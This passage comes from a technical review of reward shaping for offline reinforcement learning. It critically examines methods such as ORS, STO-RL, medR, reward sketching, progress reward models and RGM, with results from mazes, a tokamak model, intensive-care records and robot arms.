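averaged over the recorded next action a′. This is the bootstrapping equation again. An ORS reward is therefore already a value: the value of the recorded behaviour in a task that charges for squared distance at every step. This look ahead separates ORS from a reward based on the present distance alone.

This example uses the corridor with all three recordings, a discount factor of 0.9 and an agent that stays at the goal, state 4, once it arrives. The ORS reward is 0 for the step from state 3 to the goal and −0.1 for the step from state 2. From state 1, going forwards earns −0.49 and going back earns −4.38. Going back earns less because the recorded behaviour after a step back spends more time far from the goal.

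The reward does not have the potential-based form, so it can add information. In the shortened corridor, with the step back from 3 to 2, no recording contains state 4, but we can still measure distances to it. Going forwards from 1 earns −2.58 and going back earns −5.81, and an agent that bootstraps to convergence goes forwards, unlike one with potential-based shaping. These numbers come from the exact formula. The trained model would have to evaluate a goal outside its training data, because Venugopal and colleagues drew all their training goals from the recordings.

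### A theorem that assumes a convenient maze

Venugopal and colleagues prove that the best policy under the ORS reward reaches the goal in the fewest possible steps. They make four assumptions:

1. Every action has a certain outcome.
2. From every state, some action leads one step closer to the goal.
3. States that are more steps from the goal also have a larger squared straight-line distance to it, by at least a fixed amount per step.
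4. If one state is a step closer to the goal than another, the recorded behaviour does not take the agent from the closer state to somewhere further away than it takes it from the other.

The third assumption fails in an ordinary U-shaped maze where the start is at the end of the upper arm and the goal is two cells below it, at the end of the lower arm, with a wall between them. Over the six steps from start to goal, the squared straight-line distance to the goal rises from 4 to 5 to 8, then falls to 5, 4, 1 and 0. The fourth assumption also fails easily, because an agent recorded on its way to one goal will often walk away from another.

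Where the third assumption does hold, the shortest path keeps the agent as close to the goal as possible at every moment, so a reward of minus the squared distance would also make that path optimal, without a model of the future. The theorem therefore cannot explain why ORS should do better than straight-line distance. It also covers only the exact reward, whereas the implementation estimates the reward from the generative network's errors. The paper proves only that the true squared distance is at most a constant times this estimate, which does not guarantee that the estimate ranks actions correctly.

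### Thirteen datasets

The main evidence for ORS comes from experiments by Venugopal and colleagues on 13 datasets from OGBench, a collection of offline goal-reaching tasks. In these tasks, a simulated ant walks through mazes, or a robot arm moves cubes, opens drawers and windows, or solves button puzzles. The experiments used five test goals per dataset and eight seeds. On average, IQL with sparse rewards succeeded in 20.0% of attempts, Go-Fresh in 35.8%, and ORS in 44.2%. All three methods used the same basic learner and sampled goals for value training in the same way.

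In the table, "best unshaped" is the highest score on each dataset among all the competitors except Go-Fresh, including methods that use imitation, subgoals or multi-step returns. This favors the unshaped methods, because the best one is chosen for each dataset after the results are known.

| Dataset | IQL, sparse | Best unshaped | Go-Fresh | ORS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antmaze-large-navigate | 34 | 91 | 88 | 88 |
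| Antmaze-giant-navigate | 0 | 72 | 30 | 56 |
| Antmaze-large-explore | 1 | 15 | 38 | 22 |
| Cube-double-play | 40 | 40 | 17 | 45 |
| Cube-triple-play | 7 | 7 | 18 | 37 |
| Cube-triple-noisy | 2 | 9 | 5 | 22 |
| Puzzle-4x4-play | 26 | 85 | 74 | 70 |
| Puzzle-4x4-noisy | 29 | 29 | 50 | 56 |
| Puzzle-4x5-play | 14 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Puzzle-4x6-play | 12 | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| Puzzle-4x6-noisy | 18 | 18 | 19 | 19 |
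| Scene-play | 51 | 63 | 56 | 80 |
| Scene-noisy | 26 | 33 | 34 | 40 |
| Mean | 20.0 | 38.2 | 35.8 | 44.2 |

In the giant maze, replacing the sparse reward with ORS raised the success rate from 0% to 56%, which seems to be the strongest evidence for shaping. However, HIQL, which learns from a goal indicator and chooses nearer subgoals, reached 72% there. The indicator therefore contained enough information to solve the maze, but plain IQL could not extract it. On the 4x4 puzzle, a form of multi-step bootstrapping reached 85% with a sparse reward, compared with 70% for ORS.

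No unshaped method did well on all 13 datasets, however. HIQL averaged 20.0%, the same as plain IQL, because it failed on most of the robot-arm tasks. ORS's clearest advantage is with three cubes, where it reached 37% and no unshaped method got above 7%. Its average is six percentage points higher even when it is compared with the best unshaped method for each dataset. Methods with subgoals or multi-step returns could also use a shaped reward.

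Go-Fresh has the best result on the exploratory maze dataset antmaze-large-explore, at 38%, perhaps because of its extra reward for progress at close range. Venugopal and colleagues write that only ORS and Go-Fresh ever succeed on this dataset, but their tables also list 15% for SAW, which trains a single policy using subgoals, 8% for a method that learns only state values, and 1% for sparse-reward IQL.

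### Does the estimated value rise along the way?

The value of an agent's state should rise at every step along an expert's path. Venugopal and colleagues tested how often it falls instead. For five expert paths through the giant maze, they calculated the exact discounted sum of rewards from each state, then added random noise. At low noise, the value fell about a tenth as often with ORS as with the sparse reward.

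This supports the explanation that shaping helps by making neighbouring states far from the goal easier to rank. However, the errors were artificial, so the result does not show that trained networks make them. The errors were also assumed to be proportional to the values, which makes a large difference in a long corridor.

The ORS reward alone is not a good substitute for a learned value. When Venugopal and colleagues used the reward as the value in the same calculation, the value fell more often than with ORS at low noise. In the scene task, where the arm handles several objects, training a policy directly on the reward also gave worse results than first learning Q-values from it. One likely reason is that using the reward alone, like any single-step method, improves on the recorded behaviour only once.

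IQL did worse with a shaped reward based on straight-line distance to the goal, which takes less compute, than with the sparse reward. A similar shaped reward helped in the experiment with the moving point, but that point moved across an open plane without a maze's dead ends, and the algorithms that gained most could not bootstrap. In the button puzzles, each press changes the colour of a button and its neighbours. If only one button has the wrong colour, any press leaves at least two wrong, so the agent must move further from the goal before it can solve the puzzle.

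### How much depends on tuning

IQL's parameter τ controls how closely a state's value follows the value of the best recorded action rather than the average one. Venugopal and colleagues tried three settings of τ with ORS on four datasets. Readers can use the last row and the sparse-reward column to see what a single fixed setting would achieve.

| Dataset | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.75 | τ = 0.9 | IQL, sparse |
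|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antmaze-giant-navigate | 56 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Puzzle-4x4-play | 70 | 40 | 21 | 26 |
| Scene-play | 70 | 80 | 71 | 51 |
| Cube-triple-play | 4 | 27 | 37 | 7 |
| Mean | 50.0 | 40.5 | 32.5 | 21.0 |

In the giant maze, ORS succeeds in 56% of attempts with one setting of this parameter and 1% with another. The best setting for the maze is the worst for three cubes, where it makes ORS perform worse than the sparse reward. Even so, using any one of the three settings throughout gives a higher average than sparse-reward IQL. How much shaping helps on these datasets depends on a setting that a user could not check without running the policy in the environment.

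The other settings for ORS also vary between datasets, including the imitation strength, discount factor and reward scale. For sparse-reward IQL, Venugopal and colleagues used the best settings published with OGBench. They had to adapt Go-Fresh considerably because its original way of choosing goals gave success rates near zero, even after they replaced its learner with IQL. The averages therefore reflect some difference in tuning as well as in rewards.

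### Subgoals from a language model

A designer may know the order in which things must happen without knowing any distances. In *STO-RL*, Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask a language model for this order. For a maze, the prompt contains the map, the start and the goal. The model replies with a sequence of stages and assigns every cell to one. In a U-shaped maze, the stages were the top corridor, the connecting passage and the path leading left to the goal.

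If k is the number of the agent's current stage, t the time step and T the maximum length of an episode, the potential is

Φ(s, t) = −t / (T · k).

The method adds a shaping reward, γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t), to an indicator that is 1 at the goal, and IQL learns from the sum. In the U-shaped maze, T is 200 and γ is 0.996. Moving from the first stage to the second at step 10 gives a shaping reward of about 0.023, while staying in the first stage gives about −0.005.

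Gu and colleagues prove that, if γ exceeds (T − 1)/T, the shaping term left over at the end of an episode makes a shorter successful path better than a longer one. Because the potential depends on the time step, the usual guarantee about optimal policies requires values that also depend on it. The state in the mazes contains only position and velocity, so the guarantee does not strictly apply.

The leftover term may also help the algorithm learn from failed recordings. A recording that runs out of time in stage k has a total shaping reward of −γᵀ/k, which is −0.45, −0.22 and −0.15 for stages 1, 2 and 3. If the algorithm treats the time limit as the end of the episode, recordings that got further count as better even if none reached the goal, as in the corridor with recordings that stop.

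Gu and colleagues first tested two small grid worlds. All the algorithms, including IQL with the sparse reward, solved both in every trial, although only 14% of the recordings in one of them reached the goal. Shaping made training faster but did not change the final policy's success. Two mazes with continuous movement gave larger differences:

| Success rate | U-shaped maze | Medium maze |
|---|---|---|
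| Recordings | 49% | 51% |
| IQL, sparse reward | 24% | 17% |
| Imitation with the same subgoals | 21% | 58% |
| HIQL | 47% | 38% |
| STO-RL | 68% | 55% |

Shaping raised IQL's success rate by 44 percentage points in one maze and 38 in the other. In the medium maze, though, imitation with the language model's subgoals and no reward did about as well as shaped IQL, given the uncertainty in rates measured over 100 trials each, so the subgoals may have been more useful than the shaping in that maze.

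The time limit in the U-shaped maze also complicates the comparison. Trials with STO-RL lasted an average of 195.1 steps of a possible 200. If failures count as 200 steps, the successful trials averaged about 193 steps, compared with 197 for sparse-reward IQL and 182 for the successful recordings. Both learned policies typically reached the goal close to the limit, so a slightly longer limit might have changed their success rates substantially.

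The language model made mistakes that a person looking at the map would have noticed. For the medium maze, its third stage was the upper-right corridor, which is a dead end. Gu and colleagues tried four models, and some of the others made the same kind of error, but STO-RL achieved similar success with their subgoals. That is encouraging, although the method cannot correct a wrong stage.

### How many successes the recordings contained

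Shin and colleagues' argument for shaping depends on recordings without a complete success, but most of these comparisons do not clearly use such data. Gu and colleagues made their four datasets by choosing at every step between an expert's action and a random one. About half the recordings reached the goal in three of the datasets, and 14% did in the fourth. Their results are evidence that shaping can help IQL use successes that are already in the data.

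The random walks of Brandfonbrener and colleagues are closer to the problem. Few of them spent much time in the goal region, and with the ring of fire, perhaps hardly any had a positive return. But the data included the goal and steps leading into it. Go-Fresh's random recordings started all over the U-shaped maze and totalled ten million steps. Full journeys from the test start to the furthest room were probably rare, but their individual parts were common. Mezghani and colleagues list wide coverage as the main requirement of their method.

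OGBench's "navigate" recordings come from a fairly competent ant that walks to one random goal after another, and its "explore" recordings come from poor but wide-ranging exploration. The data may not contain a complete test route, but it should contain the parts. In the cube datasets, a scripted arm repeatedly moves a random cube to a random place or onto another cube. The data may not contain the exact arrangement of three cubes used in a test, even though the arm has made every kind of move needed to produce it. ORS's large gain with three cubes is therefore the most relevant result for recordings that lack complete successes. Venugopal and colleagues did not count how many of the test arrangements the data contained.

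Missing goals are even more likely in the button puzzles. A 4x4 puzzle has 65,536 possible patterns, a 4x5 puzzle about a million and a 4x6 puzzle nearly 17 million. On the "play" data, ORS improved on sparse-reward IQL by 44 points in the smallest puzzle but by only 6 and 8 points in the larger ones. The larger puzzles are also harder for other reasons, so missing goals may not fully explain the smaller gains. Venugopal and colleagues expect shaping to work poorly in tasks such as a long combination lock, where almost every state is far from success and the predicted futures differ too little to guide the agent.

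## Shaped rewards on data from reactors, hospitals and robots

In the comparisons of sparse and shaped rewards so far, researchers could run every learned policy in a simulator and change a setting when it failed. Hospitals cannot test policies on patients this way. In *Mind the Gap*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) raise this as an objection to shaping itself, because designers normally find a good shaped reward by trial and error, which takes many online tests that offline learning rules out. The bicycle's designers could see it riding in circles, but with only a dataset they would have had to find the fault by studying the reward function.

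A person can check a goal indicator for errors by looking at the states it marks as successes, but a fault in a shaped reward may show only in the behaviour the reward produces. Researchers who work with data from real systems have therefore needed ways to test shaped rewards without a trial on the system itself, and some of these ways are much better than others.

### A fusion reactor, by way of a model

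A tokamak uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, an extremely hot ionised gas, to produce nuclear fusion. Venugopal and colleagues applied ORS, their shaped reward based on predicted future states, to recordings from the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. The cleaned dataset had about 50,000 samples, or about 21 minutes of plasma if each sample is one 25-millisecond control step. The policy sets the injected power, torque and deuterium gas, and the power of another heating system. In each of three tasks, it has to hold one property of the plasma at a target: the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, the electron density or the ion rotation.

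Venugopal and colleagues present these as real-world tasks, but they ran the policies on a learned model of the plasma, not on the reactor, because they could not get reactor time at short notice. Such a model can expose a bad reward without running the reactor. But it is least reliable in conditions that few recorded discharges reached, and a faulty reward may lead a policy to those conditions.

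The scores below are the negative of the total distance from the target, averaged over ten targets and four seeds, with 95% margins. Only ORS and Go-Fresh learn from a shaped reward.

| Method | Pressure ratio | Electron density | Ion rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORS | −44.8 ± 8.4 | −26.9 ± 6.6 | −22.4 ± 0.6 |
| Go-Fresh | −48.2 ± 11.7 | −38.6 ± 12.6 | −28.9 ± 7.4 |
| HIQL | −45.3 ± 3.8 | −49.8 ± 7.5 | −24.4 ± 1.3 |
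| SAW | −51.4 ± 8.2 | −44.0 ± 2.3 | −26.4 ± 5.1 |
| IQL with multi-step returns | −88.7 ± 44.3 | −25.6 ± 4.1 | −57.4 ± 46.6 |
| OTA, another multi-step method | −67.7 ± 9.7 | −27.1 ± 2.5 | −30.1 ± 6.9 |
| SMORE, which matches state distributions | −56.1 ± 12.7 | −54.0 ± 10.8 | −28.5 ± 6.7 |

ORS has the best average on two tasks and is a close second on density, where multi-step returns with a sparse reward did slightly better. Its main advantage is consistency, since every other method has a much lower average on at least one task. But the intervals are wide, and those for ORS and Go-Fresh overlap on all three tasks. On rotation, where ORS does best, the gap between its interval and HIQL's is only 0.1.

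It is hard to tell how much of this comes from shaping, because the comparison leaves out plain IQL with a sparse reward, which would have isolated the effect. The score also favors ORS, since both it and the ORS reward are based on distance from the target. A goal indicator gives no credit during training for the near misses that the test rewards. For a tracking task like this one, a distance-based reward is close to a direct measure of what the operator wants.

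The proof that ORS preserves the best policy does not apply here either. It assumes that each action in a given state has only one possible outcome, but Venugopal and colleagues describe the plasma's behaviour as stochastic.

### Survival as a sparse reward

*medR* compares shaped rewards with the obvious sparse reward for intensive care, which depends on whether the patient survives. It uses the records of 7,501 patients with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), 2,168 on ventilators and 857 on continuous dialysis. At each hourly time step, the policy chooses doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, ventilator settings, or the intensity of dialysis. The sparse reward is +100 if the patient leaves intensive care alive, −100 if the patient dies there, and 0 at every other step.

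The paper's own reward drops survival altogether and uses

R = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t) − λC(a),

where C(a) grows with the intensity of treatment and λ sets how much that matters. The potential is

Φ(s, t) = δ(t) · Σ w_f S_f U_f,

summed over a set of measurements f, such as heart rate. S_f is high when the measurement is near its healthy range, U_f shrinks as the measurement gets older, and w_f is a weight. The factor δ(t) falls over time to discourage long stays. A language model chooses the measurements, clinicians check the choice, and the language model then writes several versions of the reward as computer code.

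Nobody can try these versions of the reward on patients, so *medR* tests them on the records. It correlates the total reward of each recorded stay with the patient's survival (which is no longer part of the reward), with how recent the measurements were, and with how much the patient improved for the amount of treatment given. It then picks the version that best balances the three.

This is a much weaker test than a trial. Sicker patients have worse measurements and die more often under any treatment, so a reward can correlate well with survival without separating good decisions from bad ones.

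*medR* gives up the guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy, arguing that survival is a poor guide to the quality of care. A robust patient may survive bad decisions, and a very ill one may die despite good ones. An agent that pursues survival alone may also learn needlessly aggressive treatment. The first two problems are noise, which would average out over enough patients without changing which policy is best, though 857 patients may be far too few. The third is a difference in goals. If doctors want patients to recover with as little intervention as possible, a reward for survival omits part of the task, and shaping that preserves the best policy under that reward would not correct this.

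Without a survival reward underneath, however, the potentials have to define the task on their own, and the telescoping sum limits what they can express. If the learner uses the same γ, the return of a stay of T hours is

γᵀΦ(s_T, T) − Φ(s₀, 0) − λ · (discounted cost of treatment).

Apart from the treatment cost, only the patient's condition at the end of the record matters. Two 72-hour records with the same first and last measurements and the same treatment costs have the same return, whether the patient recovered in hour 10 or in hour 70. This contradicts the claim in *medR* that the decay δ(t) forces the agent to stabilise patients early. The reward makes sense only because records end while the potential still has some weight. If they had no end, or if δ(t) reached zero before they ended, the potentials would cancel out and the best policy would be to withhold treatment.

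*medR* trained policies with BCQ for sepsis and ventilation and with IQL for dialysis. It estimated their returns by a form of importance sampling, reweighting the recorded hospital stays to fit the new policy. These estimates use a separate reward function written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1.

| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the clinicians' own decisions) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
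| Survival or death | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Hand-made reward for improving measurements | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Both combined | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| *medR*, with code by GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

On sepsis and ventilation, all the shaped rewards in the table beat the survival reward. *medR* scores highest, although on sepsis its interval overlaps with that of the hand-made reward, which uses a standard organ-failure score. On dialysis, the four learned policies score about the same, with margins of ±13 to 18 points.

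The scores are in units of DeepSeek-R1's reward and do not estimate how many patients would live. If that reward depends mostly on vital signs, as the shaped rewards do, the test favours policies trained to improve them. *medR* reports the sepsis result as a 77.3% improvement over clinicians, but the percentage depends on where the reward's zero lies. The estimates may also rest on few patients. Among sepsis survivors, the learned policy chose the same combination of doses as the clinicians in only 28% of time steps, so few records follow it for long.

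### Progress drawn by hand

Real trials are possible with robots, but slow. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) asked people to watch a video of a robot arm and draw a curve showing how far the task had progressed at each moment. The annotators agreed on which of two moments was better but not on the scale, so the reward model learned the order of frames within an episode and which frames counted as success. Cabi and colleagues then used the model to label all their stored recordings, including many from other tasks, and trained a policy on them offline.

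From ten starting positions per task, the final policies lifted a green block 80% of the time and stacked it on a red one 60% of the time. Both rates fell to zero when the training data included only recordings of the task itself and left out recordings of other behaviour, some of it random. These experiments varied the data and the algorithm but not the reward, so they do not show whether marking the successful frames would have been enough.

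They do support the objection in *Mind the Gap*. Early policies exploited what Cabi and colleagues call "delusions", undesired behaviours that the reward model scored highly. The team found these by running the robot, asked people to sketch rewards for those episodes, and retrained both the reward model and the policy. Each policy was trained offline, but correcting the reward model depended on running the robot, usually for two or three rounds. In the stacking task, the first policy picked up the block and dropped it, the second tried to stack it, and the third succeeded.

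Cabi and colleagues also note that sketching works poorly for some tasks, including those where speed matters and cyclic ones such as walking. There is no natural way to draw a curve that rises towards completion for a behaviour like circling a maze.

### Progress scores against success labels

Newer reward models cover many tasks, so the user only has to describe the task in words and perhaps supply an image of the goal. According to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), estimating progress is harder than judging success, partly because the same image can represent different amounts of progress in different tasks.

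Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained such a model on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. In a successful demonstration with T frames, the progress target for frame t is t/T. A model trained only on these targets may learn that later frames are better, which doesn't help it judge failures. Robometer therefore also learns to choose the better of two trajectories, including failed attempts and videos that run partly backwards to imitate lost progress. On a simulated benchmark, the rank correlation between its final scores and the true quality of the attempts was 0.63 with progress targets alone, 0.74 with comparisons added, and 0.92 when the training data also included failures.

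Liang and colleagues also compared progress scores with a sparse reward by training IQL with each on the same offline data, a mixture of expert and noisy recordings of two tasks on a real robot arm. The progress scores came from Robometer and from the model in *RoboReward* (2026), which rates progress from 1 to 5. Training with Robometer gave a success rate on average 2.4 times that of the better alternative, while RoboReward did about as well as the sparse reward. Robometer worked best with a discount factor of 0.9, the lowest of the three values tried with each reward. This fits the earlier calculations for a long corridor, where shaping made up for a low discount factor.

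Each success rate comes from only 20 trials. Liang and colleagues also reported results for each reward at its best discount factor and best point in training, which a user could not identify without access to the robot. The data included expert demonstrations, so the result concerns how well IQL uses recorded successes, not whether it can learn without them.

*Dream2Reward* (2026) compares several progress models on four tabletop tasks, with 100 recorded trajectories per task. Across 200 trials, policies trained offline with its own model succeeded 34.5% of the time, compared with 28% for Robometer, 22.5% for Robo-Dopamine and 17% for behaviour cloning. The lead over behaviour cloning is too large to be explained by chance in the trials, but the lead over Robometer could be due to chance. The results don't show how well a success label would have worked, though a person could have marked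 the successes in a task's 100 recordings by hand in an afternoon.

In a simulated experiment in *RoboReward*, policies trained with learned progress scores did nearly as well as policies trained with the true success label, while policies trained with a learned success label did much worse. The sparse reward was therefore good enough when it was correct. Progress scores were better than the success label only when a model predicted that label, perhaps because one false success does more damage than a slightly wrong score. However, *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) found that RoboReward beat the true success reward on a simulated microwave door, though methods that scored every step did even better.

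Rewards from a progress model can also work less well than a simple success label. *RARM* (2026) tested rewards for robots that kept practising on the real task. After 90 practice episodes of handing over an object, a robot trained with a success label succeeded in 14 of 30 trials and one trained with Robometer's scores in 5 of 30. Progress scores from RARM's own model gave better results, which the paper attributes partly to success being rare during exploration. Offline learning involves no exploration, so that benefit does not carry over to a fixed dataset. Unreliable scores are still a danger there, and the problem would appear only when someone ran the trained policy.

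Using the scores as a potential would limit the damage, provided the recordings include real successes. *Event2Reward* (2026) does this with a model whose estimate can stay level when the robot stalls and fall when the robot undoes earlier work.

### Correcting a reward from one good example

*Mind the Gap* proposes reward gap minimisation (RGM), which repairs a reward without running the policy but needs a small amount of expert data. RGM adds a learned correction Δr to the given reward r̃ and adjusts Δr until the policy that is best under r̃ + Δr behaves like the expert.

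The difficulty is to know how that policy behaves without trying it. RGM makes the policy pessimistic by having it maximise

E_d[r̃ + Δr] − αD(d ‖ d_data),

where d is the share of time the policy spends on each state and action, d_data is the corresponding share in the dataset, D measures the difference between them and α sets the strength of the penalty. For this problem, Li, Hu and colleagues derive the ratio d/d_data for every recorded action directly. It is an increasing function of

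(r̃ + Δr + γV(s′) − V(s)) / α,

so actions with a higher advantage get more weight, much as in AWR. A classifier h, trained to tell the dataset from the expert data, supplies the ratio to aim for, which is 1/h − 1. If h gives a recorded action a 20% probability of coming from the dataset, the expert takes that action four times as often as the dataset does. RGM changes Δr to bring the two ratios together.

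Li, Hu and colleagues tested this on 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, with one expert trajectory per task. They reversed the sign of half or all of the rewards and scored the policies by the true reward.

| Average score | IQL | CQL | RGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 59.8 | 60.5 | 54.1 |
| Half the signs reversed | 32.0 | 35.5 | 52.0 |
| All the signs reversed | 14.0 | −0.3 | 41.9 |

RGM's score drops only a little when half the rewards are wrong. When all of them are wrong, it scores about the same as behaviour cloning, which averages 39.5, and when all are right, it scores slightly worse than the ordinary algorithms. Reversed rewards lower the scores of IQL and CQL far more here than the work on the survival instinct would suggest, but in that work Li, Misra and colleagues tuned the algorithms for each wrong reward.

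The method can also turn a goal indicator into a shaped reward. In an eight-by-eight grid with a reward of 10 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the corrected reward pointed towards the goal from most cells, including cells that the expert never visited. In two AntMaze tasks, RGM succeeded in 13.7% and 3.3% of attempts, while IQL and CQL never succeeded. The comparison put IQL and CQL at a disadvantage because Li, Hu and colleagues left out the usual step of subtracting 1 from every reward, which some offline algorithms need to perform best.

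RGM is hard to apply to the behaviours that Shin and colleagues had in mind because it requires an expert trajectory. For these behaviours, that means a complete success, which their recordings lack. Someone who could record one orbit of the maze could use RGM to correct a bad reward for orbiting, but would then have less need of a shaped reward. In a hospital, it may be unclear which recorded treatments should count as expert.

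### Causes that nobody recorded

All these methods assume that the recordings contain everything that influenced both the decisions and their results. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, show what can happen to a learned potential when this assumption fails. In their example, a robot walks along a hallway with small or big steps. When it is unsteady, the right step size varies at random. The demonstrator can sense the right size, but the learner cannot, and the recordings omit it.

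For a learner in this position, the true values at the start of the hallway are 5.0 when unsteady and 5.5 when stable, so a potential based on them encourages the robot to regain its balance. Recordings of a demonstrator who always picks the right size when unsteady give 10 for both states, so the potential no longer encourages this. Recordings of one who always picks the wrong size give −23 when unsteady and −42 when stable, so the potential penalises regaining balance. More recordings of the same kind would not correct these values.

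Li, Zhang and Bareinboim replace the estimated value with an upper bound,

V̄(s) = maxₐ [p(R + V̄(s′)) + (1 − p)(b + V̄_max)].

Here p is the share of visits to s in which the demonstrator took action a, R is the average reward that followed, and V̄(s′) is averaged over the recorded next states. The highest possible reward is b, and V̄_max is the highest bound for any state at the next step. On the remaining visits the demonstrator did something else, perhaps for an unrecorded reason, so the formula uses the best possible result for a. With several datasets, one takes the lowest bound for each state. For the walking robot this gives 9.0 and 9.5, which are too high but differ by the correct amount.

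They also tested grid worlds in which an unrecorded wind can blow the agent into lava. One demonstrator took a dangerous route, but only when the air was still. Agents learned more slowly with potentials computed from the recordings in the ordinary way, but found the right route sooner with the upper bound.

Those agents learned online, where real experience eventually corrects the values. An offline agent gets no such experience. Going back to a goal indicator would not help, because the recordings contain no case of the wind blowing anyone into the lava on the dangerous route, so bootstrapping from a plain indicator overrates that route too. A learned reward can repeat the mistake. For example, ORS predicts where recorded actions lead, so it would predict a safe crossing.

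In hospital data, the bias can be in the opposite direction. If doctors give the strongest drugs to the patients who look sickest, and the records omit what the doctors saw, the drugs will appear to do harm. *medR* gives less weight to old measurements, but this does not correct for what the records omit.
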